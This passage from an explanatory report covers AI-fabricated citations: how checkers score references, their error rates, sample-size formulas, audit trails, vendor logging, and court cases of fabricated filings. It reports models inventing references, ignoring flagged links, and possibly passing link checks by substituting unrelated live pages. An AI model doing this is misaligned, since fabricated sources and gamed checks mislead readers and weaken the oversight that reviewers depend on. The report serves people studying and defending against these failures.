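Each part runs from 0 to 1. The title part measures how similar the wording is, the author part measures how much the surnames overlap, and the venue part measures how similar the journal or conference names are. The year part is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the year is one off, and 0 otherwise. A reference is labeled "existing" if its best score is 0.85 or more, "unresolved" if it is at least 0.60 but below 0.85, and "fabricated" if it is lower or there is no candidate.

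Some invented examples show what the labels can hide. They assume that the authors part is the share of surnames that match.

| What the model wrote | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Real paper, everything right | 1.00 | Existing |
| Real paper, half the authors invented | 0.90 | Existing |
| Real paper, year wrong by three | 0.85 | Existing |
| Real title, all authors invented | 0.80 | Unresolved |
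| Invented title 70 per cent similar to a real one, invented authors, plausible year and journal | 0.62 | Unresolved |

"Existing" therefore means that there is probably such a paper, not that the entry is correct.

Zhao's team tested the labels by looking up 100 references by hand:

| Software's label | People: existing | People: unresolved | People: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 1 | 0 |
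| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The software's label matched the human label in 75 of the 100 cases. Precision, or how often people agreed with the software when it used a given label, was 0.97 for "existing", 0.88 for "fabricated" and 0.43 for "unresolved". The analyst can therefore focus most of her effort on the unresolved group.

The 75 per cent figure probably overstates agreement in everyday use. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of each label, while in the full experiment the unresolved group was usually the largest. With the mix of labels that GPT-4o produced under the plainest prompt, agreement would be about 68 per cent. If 16 in every 35 of its unresolved references were fabricated, GPT-4o's fabrication rate under that prompt would rise from 28 to about 50 per cent. None of the 32 accepted references in the sample was found to be fabricated,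 but the true share among accepted references could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

Naboulsi got a worse result. Matching references against five databases agreed with one person's blind labels on only 46 per cent of a hand-checked sample, partly because the software could not distinguish works that don't exist from works that its databases don't cover. Naboulsi had also planned to trust every reference that the databases confirmed, a rule that had worked on earlier data but failed on the new data. Rechecking 6,852 of the confirmed references raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabrication from 57 to 74 per cent for chat-trained models asked to cite sources. A firm that buys a checker should hand-check some of the references the checker accepts as well as those it flags.

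The measured hallucination rate depends as much on the match threshold as on the databases. Naser scored matches from 0 to 100 and required at least 80. Lowering the threshold to 65 cut Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 56.8 to 22.8 per cent and moved GPT-5-nano from second place among ten models to fifth. A vendor's quoted rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold.

A high catch rate can also mislead when a tool is tested only on fabricated references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, mainly because their listed authors did not match any real paper. Each of the six it missed resembled a single real paper in both title and authors. Because the test included no genuine references, a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100. False alarms are common enough that *Zero-Cost Detection* recommends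 sending references that fail a check to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

### Checking links

Web links are easier to test because software can request the page. In a correction experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models urlhealth, a small program that reports whether a link works and applies the team's archive test to missing pages. It labels any other result, such as a refused request, "unknown". The models answered 435 expert questions with web search and could test and replace their links before finishing.

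| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links in final answers | Links left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

(The last column is a share of all the links that the models proposed, including those they later dropped.)

These are large improvements for a program of only 83 lines, but the unknown links make them less certain. In a separate sample of 600 such links, opened in a real browser, 89 per cent led to a live page or to a working site that blocked access, and 11 per cent were dead. If each model's share of dead links in that sample applied here, dead links among the unknowns would make up about 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of all links, which is more than the broken links in the final answers.

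The analyst can use the reason for each "unknown" to decide which to check first. The page was dead in 48 per cent of cases where the program had failed to connect at all, but in only 0.3 per cent of cases where the site had refused it access. She can start with the failed connections and leave the refusals until she reads those sources anyway.

The same tool helped a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, much less. The model called the program but then proposed the flagged links again, and 7.5 per cent of the links in its final answers still did not work. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 apparently invented addresses remained. Running the link check after the model has finished, with ordinary software that marks every failure for the reader, is safer than relying on the model to act on the result.

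A model can also pass this test by replacing a broken link with a live page that has nothing to do with the claim.

### Asking a second model

Someone short of time may paste the reference list into another chatbot and ask which entries are fake. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on references from real manuscripts, of which 2,889 were correct and 467 were bad, including real works with wrong details.

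| Checker | Bad references missed | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 14% |
| Shi and colleagues' own system | 5% | 5% |

At its current rates, GPT-5.2 would flag about 20 entries in a list of 38 correct references and two bad ones, and 18 of those flagged would be correct. The analyst would still have to look up half the list, and GPT-5.2 would miss one bad reference in five on average.

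GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 correct entries in a tidier set of references with artificially planted errors. A perfect result on clean examples can therefore be weak evidence of how a tool will handle a real bibliography, with its abbreviated journals and missing fields. Shi's team looked for the cause in the chat versions of such models and found that they did not reliably search even when told to, so they may have judged some references from memory. The team's own system searches for every reference it has not already verified, which probably explains much of its advantage. But the team also built the test, so the system needs an independent trial.

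A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often models go wrong on the same items. It found that three leading models from different developers, used as checkers on research tasks, shared only 16 per cent of their errors on average. The findings may be compatible because the measures differ. The second measure is more relevant to choosing a checker, and it favours using a different developer's model.

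Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 software documents, including code and tutorials. One review by the model that wrote the documents and one by another developer's model together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come simply from that model being the better reviewer. None of the errors was a fabricated reference, so the ranking of these methods may apply to citations better than the percentages do.

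Models are a poor choice for checking whether a source supports a claim, the question that takes people longest. The study of research checkers found that they often accepted partial evidence as complete, which lets overstated claims through. It is safer to ask for the supporting sentence and page, as the analyst's new template does. Checkers that depend on web search can also change without notice. Naboulsi's model-based judge became worse at finding real works partway through the project, so it labeled more of them fabricated.

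Comparing output from several models also helps identify fabricated references. In Naser's data, 16.5 per cent of the titles that only one model produced matched a real work, compared with 95.6 per cent of those that three or more models produced. Repeating the request to one model had a similar effect: 28.6 per cent of references that appeared in one of three runs were real, compared with 88.9 per cent of those that appeared at least twice. Repeated runs need a temperature above 0 so that the output can vary. A real but little-known study is likely to fail these checks, because the works that models recalled correctly were typically cited several hundred times or more.

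### What gets through

No check catches everything, and a long reference list gives even a good one many chances to fail. Let f be the share of references that are fabricated, c the share of those that the check catches, and n the number of references. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one fabricated reference survives is:

1 − (1 − f × (1 − c))ⁿ

With 40 references, 5 per cent fabricated and a check that catches 90 per cent, each reference has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 chance of being a surviving fabrication. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. Other values for a list of 40 are:

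| Fabricated before the check | No check | Catches 80% | Catches 90% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 55% | 33% | 4% |
| 5% | 87% | 33% | 18% | 2% |
| 1% | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0.4% |

A better configuration can partly substitute for a better check, and vice versa. Cutting the fabrication rate from 5 to 1 per cent does as much good as adding a check that catches 80 per cent of fabricated references. If 5 per cent of references are fabricated, the check would have to catch more than 97 per cent of them to bring the risk that any remain in the document below 5 per cent, which almost certainly requires a person to look up every reference.

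Fabricated references tend to come in groups, so the chance that a given report contains any is somewhat lower than the figure in the table, but a report that contains one is more likely to contain several. The average in the 18 per cent example is still one surviving fabrication for every five reports.

Adding another check helps less than its catch rate suggests. Two checks that each catch 90 per cent of fabricated references would together catch 99 per cent only if their misses were independent. A fabricated reference that closely resembles a real paper may get past both.

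A team can estimate its catch rate by adding invented references to a list and counting how many the checker finds. The estimate will probably be too high. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of planted errors but 78 per cent of naturally occurring ones.

### Comparing two configurations

Published rates come from other people's questions, and often from models that have since left the menu. If the head of research wants to know whether the new template really reduces fabrication in market reports, the firm has to run its own test:

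1. Change only the template. Keep the model, effort level, search and documents the same, and write them down.
2. Choose the prompts from real work before seeing any output, and add a few that have no true answer.
3. Run every prompt with both templates, in new conversations and on the same days, so that a vendor's update cannot affect only one side.
4. Decide in advance what counts as fabricated, how long to search before calling a reference unresolved, and which denominator to use.
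5. Copy the references into one shuffled list without the template's name, so that the person classifying them cannot favour either side. Have someone else classify a sample again.
6. Report the number of requests, refusals, references, fabrications and unresolved cases for each template.

Copying out the references matters because the words "not found" in the text would reveal that the new template was used. Counting requests and refusals matters because a configuration can score well by citing less. In Naboulsi's experiment, one model gave a citation in only 5 per cent of its answers before any training to follow instructions, compared with 76 per cent for the finished version.

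Unresolved references can reverse the result. Suppose each template produces 430 references. The old one has 43 fabricated and 30 unresolved, and the new one has 22 fabricated and 80 unresolved. The new template appears to have halved the fabrication rate, from 10 to 5 per cent. But if half of the unresolved references are also fabricated, the old template has 58 fabrications and the new one has 62. The team should resolve as many cases as it can, then report the rate twice, counting the remaining unresolved references first as genuine and then as fabricated.

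The number of references needed depends on how small a difference the firm wants to detect. A standard approximation for each configuration is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fabrication rates. The 7.84 reflects two conventional choices, a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the test's power). For rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 references per configuration.

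That number applies only if every reference is independent. If references within an answer are correlated, the number becomes n × (1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of references per answer and r is the correlation between them. The table uses a correlation of 0.2, which is an assumption until the firm has its own data.

| Rates to tell apart | If independent | 5 references per answer | 20 references per answer |
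|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 | 140 | 380 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 350 | 940 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 780 | 2,070 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 | 1,620 | 4,330 |

Checking many short answers therefore takes less work than checking a few long ones. To distinguish a fabrication rate of 10 per cent from one of 5 per cent, the firm could use about 155 prompts with five references each, or about 104 prompts with twenty each, but the second option would require checking more than twice as many references. The prompts still have to resemble the real work, and a template with a low fabrication rate at five references may have a higher one at thirty.

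Testing both templates on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because an obscure topic then counts against both. The formula ignores this, so it tends to overestimate the number. The team can calculate the final margin of error as Zhao and colleagues did, by drawing a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculating the difference between the templates, and doing this 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Drawing whole prompts instead of single references keeps each answer's references together.

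Even the short version means checking about 1,560 references across the two templates, which would take 78 hours at three minutes each. Automatic matching can confirm the easy ones, but it may make more errors on one template's references than on the other's. Naboulsi compared prompts that asked for citations with prompts that asked only for long answers, and found a gap in fabrication rates of 12.6 percentage points with the original method and 28.4 with the corrected one. The databases had wrongly confirmed more references for the prompts that produced more citations. Checking a sample from each template by hand would reveal such a problem.

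A small firm may prefer to look only for large differences. It can detect a very bad setup in an afternoon by checking 40 references from different answers, but finding no fabrications among them is still compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 7 per cent.

### When to repeat the test

The result applies to the configuration that the firm tested, so the main reason to repeat the test is a change in that configuration, such as a new model. Newer models do not always hallucinate less. In Naser's audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 56.8 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for Haiku 3.5. A change in the default effort level, the search tool, the template or the usual document length also justifies another test. So does a move into a new field, because a template that works for heat pumps in Germany may fail for district heating in Moldova, where there are fewer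 sources to cite.

Some changes are unannounced, or the firm misses the announcement. Running a fixed set of 20 or 30 prompts every month and after every known update can help detect them. The set is too small to measure a modest change, but it will show whether the tool has stopped searching or started filling empty cells again. If the results suggest such a change, the team should first run the checker on a few references whose status it already knows, since the checker itself may have changed. If those results are correct, the team should run the full comparison.

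## Keeping an audit trail

The analyst's checks are of little use to others unless she writes them down. Suppose a client questions a sentence in her market report in June 2027, after she has left the firm and OpenAI has replaced the model. Her successor has the finished document and perhaps some old chats. A good audit trail would show him which configuration produced the sentence, what sources the model had, what she changed, and what somebody checked and found.

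The vendor's software can log part of the audit trail automatically, but not checks made outside the chat. If a user opens a report at page 14 and finds a different number from the one ChatGPT gave, the log won't show it. Her successor could read every message she sent to ChatGPT and still be unable to answer a client's question about the number. Half a page of her own notes would be enough to answer it.

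### A worked entry

This example is invented, including the figures and sources. On 27 November 2026 the analyst asks for a paragraph on the European heat-pump market. Leaving out the supporting quotations that her template requires, the model's answer is:

> European heat-pump sales rose 25 per cent, from 2.4 million units in 2024 to 3.0 million in 2025. Germany accounted for almost a third of the market. Sales will grow by 12 per cent a year until 2030.

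The answer cites a trade association's yearbook for the first sentence, a manufacturer's press release for the second and a research firm's "Heat Pump Outlook 2030" for the third. After checking them, she publishes this:

> European heat-pump sales rose 25 per cent, from 2.4 million units in 2024 to 3.0 million in 2025. Germany accounted for 24 per cent of the market by revenue.

Her record of the paragraph has 14 fields. A real one would give people's names.

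| Field | What to record | The analyst's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Where the text appears | European market report, section 2, paragraph 3 |
| Product | Plan and mode | ChatGPT Business, Chat mode |
| Model | Name on screen, exact identifier if available, date and time | "Latest", meaning GPT-6.2; exact release unknown; 27 November 2026, 10:40 |
| Reasoning effort | Selected level | High |
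| Web search | Whether search was on, and any evidence that the model used it | Template asks for it; three links in the answer |
| Temperature | Value, or "unknown" | Unknown |
| Standing instructions | Full text and version of each set | Market report template, version 2; no personal instructions; OpenAI's own instructions unknown |
| Request | Exact wording | "Write a paragraph on European heat-pump sales in 2025: growth since 2024, Germany's share, outlook to 2030." |
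| Supplied documents | Files and versions | Two annual reports, copies saved |
| Retrieved sources | Address, date of opening, saved copy | Yearbook and press release saved; third link did not open |
| Raw output | Complete answer before any editing | Saved as a separate file |
| Edits | Each change and who made it | Analyst corrected Germany's share, replaced its source and deleted the forecast |
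| Checker | Name and date | Analyst, 27 November; a colleague repeated the check on Germany, 30 November |
| Outcome | Decision on the passage | Published after two changes |

The results of the checks need a table of their own, with one row for each claim:

| Claim | Cited source | What the check found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose 25 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.0 million | Trade association's yearbook | Both figures on page 14; calculation correct | Kept |
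| Germany had almost a third of the market | Manufacturer's press release | The release quotes a research firm, whose own report gives 24 per cent of revenue on page 9 | Corrected, source replaced |
| Growth of 12 per cent a year until 2030 | "Heat Pump Outlook 2030" | Dead link with no archived copy; title in no catalogue and not on the firm's list of publications | Fabricated reference, claim deleted |

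The page numbers let her successor repeat the first two checks in a few minutes. If she had written only "verified", he would have to start again. The third row is worth keeping even though the forecast does not appear in the published report, because the firm needs to count deleted fabrications when it measures its fabrication rate.

She should save the template's text as well as its name, since the head of research may edit the template without renaming it. She also has to save the raw output before she starts editing. Tracked changes in a word processor can then fill in the "edits" field with no extra effort.

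Most of the first table stays the same during a session, so she can fill in the configuration once and refer to it from each paragraph. If she changes the model, effort or template, she needs a new configuration record. Paragraphs that make no factual claims don't need a claims table.

### What enterprise products log

The analyst uses ChatGPT Business, so her notes may be the best record her firm has. OpenAI offers its compliance logs to ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to Elastic, which sells a tool for collecting them.

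The Enterprise logs include the text of each message, the model, the tools it used and the web addresses it cited. OpenAI keeps them on its compliance platform for 30 days and tells customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. If a client complained in January about a report from November, the logs would be gone unless the firm had downloaded them. The conversation might still be in the user's account, unless the user had deleted it.

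By default, Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise chats until someone deletes them, but an organisation can set its own retention period of 30 days or more. Anthropic keeps the Activity Feed, a log of who did what and when, for six years. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* says the feed generally starts only when the organisation first enables the Compliance API, the interface for retrieving these records. If a firm first enables the API after a complaint, the feed won't show the activity that led to the complaint.

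Individual users can also remove evidence. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, deleting a Claude chat also deletes its messages and files, and the administrator then sees only an unnamed chat with a deletion date. An employee under investigation could therefore delete the most important part of the record unless the firm had already exported it.

Even an export of an intact chat can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Messages*, the technical description of the chat export, says the export may shorten long search results and other tool output unless the person requesting it turns the limit off. The export also omits links and images that a tool returned as separate items. For some Word, PowerPoint and PDF attachments, Anthropic keeps only the extracted text, so the firm needs its own copy of the original.

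Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the audit log in Purview, its compliance suite, records the text of Copilot conversations. One Microsoft page states that the log captures prompts and responses. Another, about agents that customers build with Copilot Studio, states that the log holds only an identifier for the transcript. CIAOPS (2026), a blog for Microsoft 365 administrators, reports that a Copilot entry shows that a conversation took place and which files it accessed, but not the wording. A sample record from Microsoft also labels each message as a prompt or a response without giving its text.

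The log probably records the event, and Microsoft stores the wording elsewhere. A separate Purview tool is designed to retrieve the wording of agent conversations. An organisation can set Microsoft retention policies to keep or delete Copilot prompts and responses. An administrator can check whether the firm can retrieve the wording by sending Copilot an unusual sentence and searching for it in Purview the next day.

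| Record | Contents | How long the vendor keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs | Messages, model, tools used, cited addresses | 30 days |
| Claude Enterprise chats | Messages, files, tool calls and results | Until someone deletes them, or the organisation's own period |
| Claude Activity Feed | Who did what and when, without the chat text | 6 years |
| Claude sessions on users' own machines | Prompts, answers and tool activity | 6 years by default |
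| Microsoft Copilot audit log | Event, files touched, message identifiers | Depends on the organisation's audit service |
| Microsoft Copilot prompts and responses | Text of the conversation | The organisation's retention policy |

Microsoft retains logs of other companies' AI products for 180 days and bills for these logs separately. Google Workspace administrators can search and export Gemini conversations with Vault, Google's archiving tool. They should run a trial export to see which settings it includes.

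### Whether the logs include the settings

Most settings in the analyst's inventory would be missing from these logs. Neither Elastic's list of fields for ChatGPT conversations nor Anthropic's list for Claude chats includes reasoning effort or temperature. Elastic's list comes from the first version of its tool, so OpenAI may log fields that Elastic doesn't collect.

The model field can also be less precise than it looks. A Claude export lists one model for the whole chat, not one for each answer, so if a user switched models halfway through, a reviewer couldn't tell from that field which model wrote which paragraph. Microsoft's sample record lists the model as "DEEP_LEO", a name most reviewers wouldn't recognize.

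Workspace agents leave a better record than ordinary ChatGPT chats. In Elastic's example, the log entry for publishing an agent lists its version, its model (GPT-5) and its reasoning effort (medium). A firm with an Enterprise plan could turn its market-report template into an agent and get a dated record of those details each time someone published a new version. The firm would still need to keep the full instructions and note when colleagues used ordinary chat instead.

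Administrators can also read their organisation's current settings, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*. Saving a dated copy every month and after every change would help a reviewer find out what the defaults were on an earlier date. The copies would not show what an individual user selected for a particular answer.

For sessions on users' own machines, such as those in Claude's Microsoft 365 add-in, Anthropic leaves the system prompt, the model's reasoning, and the data that links citations to the text out of the transcript. These sessions are kept for a long time, but a reviewer would have to get the system prompt from somewhere else.

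A firm whose own software calls a model through an API can keep the most complete record, because it can save each request with all its settings. It should also save the model name that the API returns, which may be more specific than the name in the request. The firm has to keep this record itself, since Anthropic's Compliance API does not include prompts or answers from such software. The log also needs to distinguish the settings the firm sent from those the vendor applied. These can differ, because some newer models ignore the temperature setting in a request.

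### Showing that nobody has altered the record

A record is weak evidence in a dispute if its author can change it without anyone noticing. Since December 2025, OpenAI has exported its compliance logs as "immutable" files, each covering a fixed period, according to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024, later updated). But someone could still edit a firm's downloaded copy.

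Anthropic recommends storing each exported record with its origin, the query that retrieved it, the time and a hash. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code. If the firm keeps the hashes where the author can't change them, a reviewer can recalculate them to detect later edits, but a matching hash doesn't show that the original entry was true.

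The hash also has to be computed from the right file. When Anthropic stores only the text of an uploaded document, the hash in its records is a hash of that text, so it will not match the hash of the analyst's original PDF, even if nobody has tampered with the file.

A small firm can get some of the same protection by emailing the completed record to a shared archive on the day of publication. This is less rigorous, but it would make it hard for the analyst to add a missing check six months later and claim she had done it in November.

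### Legal duties and professional guidance

No general law requires the analyst to record the temperature setting used to generate a paragraph about heat pumps. Specific record-keeping duties depend on what the AI system does and who is using it.

The EU AI Act requires providers, usually the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems to log events automatically. These systems include software for ranking job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Someone using ChatGPT to draft an ordinary market report is not using a high-risk system under the Act.

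An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A recruiter subject to the six-month minimum could not rely on logs that are deleted after 30 days. Logging an output does not check it, and the Act's general logging rule does not require a claims table like the analyst's or a record of reasoning effort.

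Auditors of company accounts have stricter documentation rules. International Standard on Auditing 230 requires a file that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work, its results and the conclusions. It binds auditors where national law or a regulator has adopted it. A separate standard, AS 1215, requires auditors of companies listed in the United States to keep their documentation for seven years. Neither standard lists AI settings, but if an auditor used a model to extract the terms of 200 leases, a file containing only the resulting spreadsheet would not show which entries someone had checked against the original leases, or how many errors they had found.

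Courts mostly care whether a lawyer verified a filing, not whether the lawyer saved the prompt. But a lawyer who has saved the ruling and noted who read it will find it much easier to answer a judge's questions.

Medical guidelines are more specific about settings, but they are not law. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a 2024 checklist for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare, asks researchers to report the model's version, the date of use, any web access, the temperature and the exact prompts. TRIPOD-LLM (2025), a broader guideline for medical research on language models, also asks for versions and settings. For systematic reviews, Cochrane and three other organisations have advised authors to name the AI tool, its version and the date they used it. Such guidance becomes binding on an author or supplier if a journal makes it a condition of publication or a client writes it into a contract.

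### Telling readers about the configuration

Readers of the report need less detail than a reviewer. A statement that the analyst used "AI assistance" is too vague, because it could mean anything from correcting commas to supplying every reference. She could write:

> We drafted sections 2 to 4 with ChatGPT Business (GPT-6.2, High reasoning effort) on 27 November 2026, using web search. An analyst opened every cited source and compared each figure with its source. The product does not show its temperature setting.

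The sentence about checking is more useful to most clients than the name of the model, but it must be true. If she had checked only a sample, the statement would need to include the sample's size and what she found.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their results support disclosing the configuration, but their abstract does not name the model. They may have named it in Vienna, but a product name and a date would have added only a few words to the abstract.

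Disclosure can lead readers to trust a report less, so an employee may be tempted to leave it out. A manager who wants honest statements should require the same statement from everyone who uses the tool, including people whose drafts needed few corrections.

### What a log cannot settle

The analyst's successor may not be able to reproduce the paragraph by entering the same settings. rhyannonjoy put the same multi-part question to an OpenAI search model three times, and the number of citations in the answers ranged from 8 to 20. Search results and web pages also change, vendors withdraw models, and even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same output. The saved output is therefore essential as a record of what the analyst received.

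An audit entry of "search on" is also incomplete, because the model may not search even when it can. In the runs for which rhyannonjoy had API records, the model always searched for live data but never for fixed facts or simple arithmetic, although the search tool was available throughout. A record of the search request is better evidence that the model searched than a menu setting or the model's own account of what it did. But even a complete list of search results does not show which results the model used to write a particular sentence.

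Reasoning summaries do not fill this gap. They are a poor guide to which references were sound, and they are sometimes missing. GPT-5.5 returned no summary in 239 of the 2,000 runs by Mobini and colleagues, though it still produced references. A firm can save the summaries for troubleshooting, but it shouldn't accept "the model checked the authors" as an entry in the checker field.

The analyst's entries can be wrong too. She may have misread page 14, or written "supported" for a source she only skimmed. Recording the page doesn't prevent these mistakes, but it lets someone else catch them.

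### Confidentiality and retention

A complete record can contain a client's unpublished accounts, a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's assessment of a weak case. Storing it for years gives more people a chance to see or steal it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Keeping every prompt forever is therefore a bad default for many firms, even if storage costs almost nothing.

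Anthropic keeps transcripts of Claude sessions on users' machines for six years by default, but for only 30 days if the organisation has enabled the settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. A hospital that needs a record for longer has to export it and protect the copy.

Employees may also misjudge which chats their employer can see. Elastic's list of ChatGPT Enterprise fields includes one that marks a chat as temporary, which implies that the compliance logs can include temporary chats. An employee who pastes a private medical letter because the chat is "temporary" may leave a copy in the company archive. The employer should explain this before employees start using the tool.

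Stored prompts can also become evidence. In a lawsuit, a court may order a firm to hand over relevant records, including an analyst's message asking the model to make a weak forecast sound certain. Legal privilege may protect some conversations, depending on the country, who wrote them and why. Deleting records after a dispute has become likely can hurt the firm more than the records themselves would, so the firm needs a way to suspend automatic deletion. Lengthening the retention period alone may come too late, because in Claude Enterprise this does not restore session transcripts that have already expired.

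A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The analyst's firm could keep the configuration, claims table and source details for as long as clients rely on the report, and delete the full conversation sooner if it contains confidential material. Her successor could still see that she had removed a fabricated forecast, but he would have to take her word for what the model originally wrote. If a contract or professional rule requires evidence of the original wording, the firm has to keep the raw output as well and restrict who can open it.

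## Organising review and sign-off

An organisation has to decide who checks sources, when they do it and who answers for the result, because an audit trail can only record whether anyone opened a source. In 2025 and 2026, several law firms and consultancies published or filed fabricated material despite having policies, training or reviewers. Court documents describe some of these failures in enough detail to show where a check was missing.

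### Where the check was missing

In June 2025, Steven Feldman, a lawyer practising alone, filed a brief in a New York trademark case that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. According to Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), Feldman said he had put the brief through three rounds of review with AI programs, one of them a citation checker, but had never checked the citations himself. He could have used the main legal databases for free at a law library, but he said he "didn't have the time" to go.

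Failla rejected part of this account, including the claim that the automated checks had introduced the errors. But even in Feldman's version, software did all three reviews and no person had read the cases. A lawyer for another defendant found the errors within two days. Feldman then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them while awaiting a hearing about the first. Failla entered default judgment against his client, who lost without a ruling on the merits.

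Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm, had far more protection, but on 9 April 2026 it still filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI fabrications. The firm explained in a letter to the court, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), that lawyers had to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and that its manual required them to check every citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy. A separate citation review then missed the errors, and the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

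The letter lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. The firm attributes some of the errors wholly or partly to people, and the citation review missed those too. This suggests that the review failed because the reviewers were not comparing citations with their sources at all, rather than because AI errors were unusually hard to spot. The letter gives no details of who did the review or how long they had.

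At the British firm Pinsent Masons, two supervisors approved a letter that neither had checked. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Judge Mullen reconstructed what happened from emails and 59 pages of AI chat. On 20 March 2026, the court asked the firm which rule allowed the court to grant part of a routine insolvency application. A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, asked the firm's AI tool. It produced the wording of a rule that does not exist and advised verifying it on the government's legislation website.

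Lawyer A sent the wording to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning the AI or the advice. Poulton had once looked for such a power herself and failed to find it, so she assumed that Lawyer A had done better. On 30 March, both supervisors received a draft letter to the court quoting the rule:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | Lawyer A sent the draft to Poulton and to Steven Cottee, the partner in charge |
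| 1.10 pm | Cottee replied that it looked "good to go", having taken the quotation at face value |
| 2.10 pm | Poulton approved it after a cursory look, because Cottee had already checked it |
| 2.27 to 2.42 pm | Lawyer A questioned the tool again, and its answers repeatedly advised checking the wording |
| 2.51 pm | Lawyer A sent the letter |

Any of the three could have found the error by opening one web page, as the judge did. His judgment also identifies a gap in what the supervisors knew. He thought that the firm should have made clear to Lawyer A the need to report whether AI had produced the research and whether anyone had checked it. (He made no final findings of fact, and Lawyer A gave no evidence.)

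Much less is known about the consultancies. Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report after an academic found references to nonexistent works. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported that GPTZero had found fabricated citations in at least four reports from PwC Middle East. PwC responded that it expected everyone to follow its quality control processes. GPTZero also found problems in a KPMG report on AI, the subject of Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (2026).

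The largest count comes from three Accenture papers, in which GPTZero listed 31 hallucinated sources, according to TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*. Fifteen were in a paper on African development written with IE University in Madrid. Accenture blamed human error and said there was no evidence that AI had generated the false sources. GPTZero sells software that detects such errors, so it benefits from publicity about them, but it says a person verified each one. Whether AI or human error produced the false sources, review failed to catch them. In their statements, neither PwC nor Accenture explained who was supposed to open the sources.

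### What the cases leave out

Organisations almost never disclose the settings behind these errors, so the cases cannot show what the defaults contributed. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* notes that the firm's letter does not even identify the technology. Feldman named several products but no settings. The corrected Deloitte report disclosed a set of tools based on GPT-4o but not the model's settings.

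In the Pinsent Masons chats, the tool described its first version of the rule as based on "general legal knowledge". It offered to search for the text only on 30 March, after it had drafted the letter. Lawyer A accepted, but the search failed. A default that made the tool search first might have helped, but the search could also have failed ten days earlier.

Outsiders found the errors in all of these cases, partly because a firm that catches a fabrication internally has no reason to announce it. The cases therefore don't show how often internal review works. Counts of court cases have similar limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 per cent of its entries to people or companies without a lawyer, or to lawyers representing themselves, and 18 per cent to lawyers acting for clients. Lee warns that the collection includes suspected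 and disputed cases and does not establish which group makes more errors.

### What a second reviewer adds

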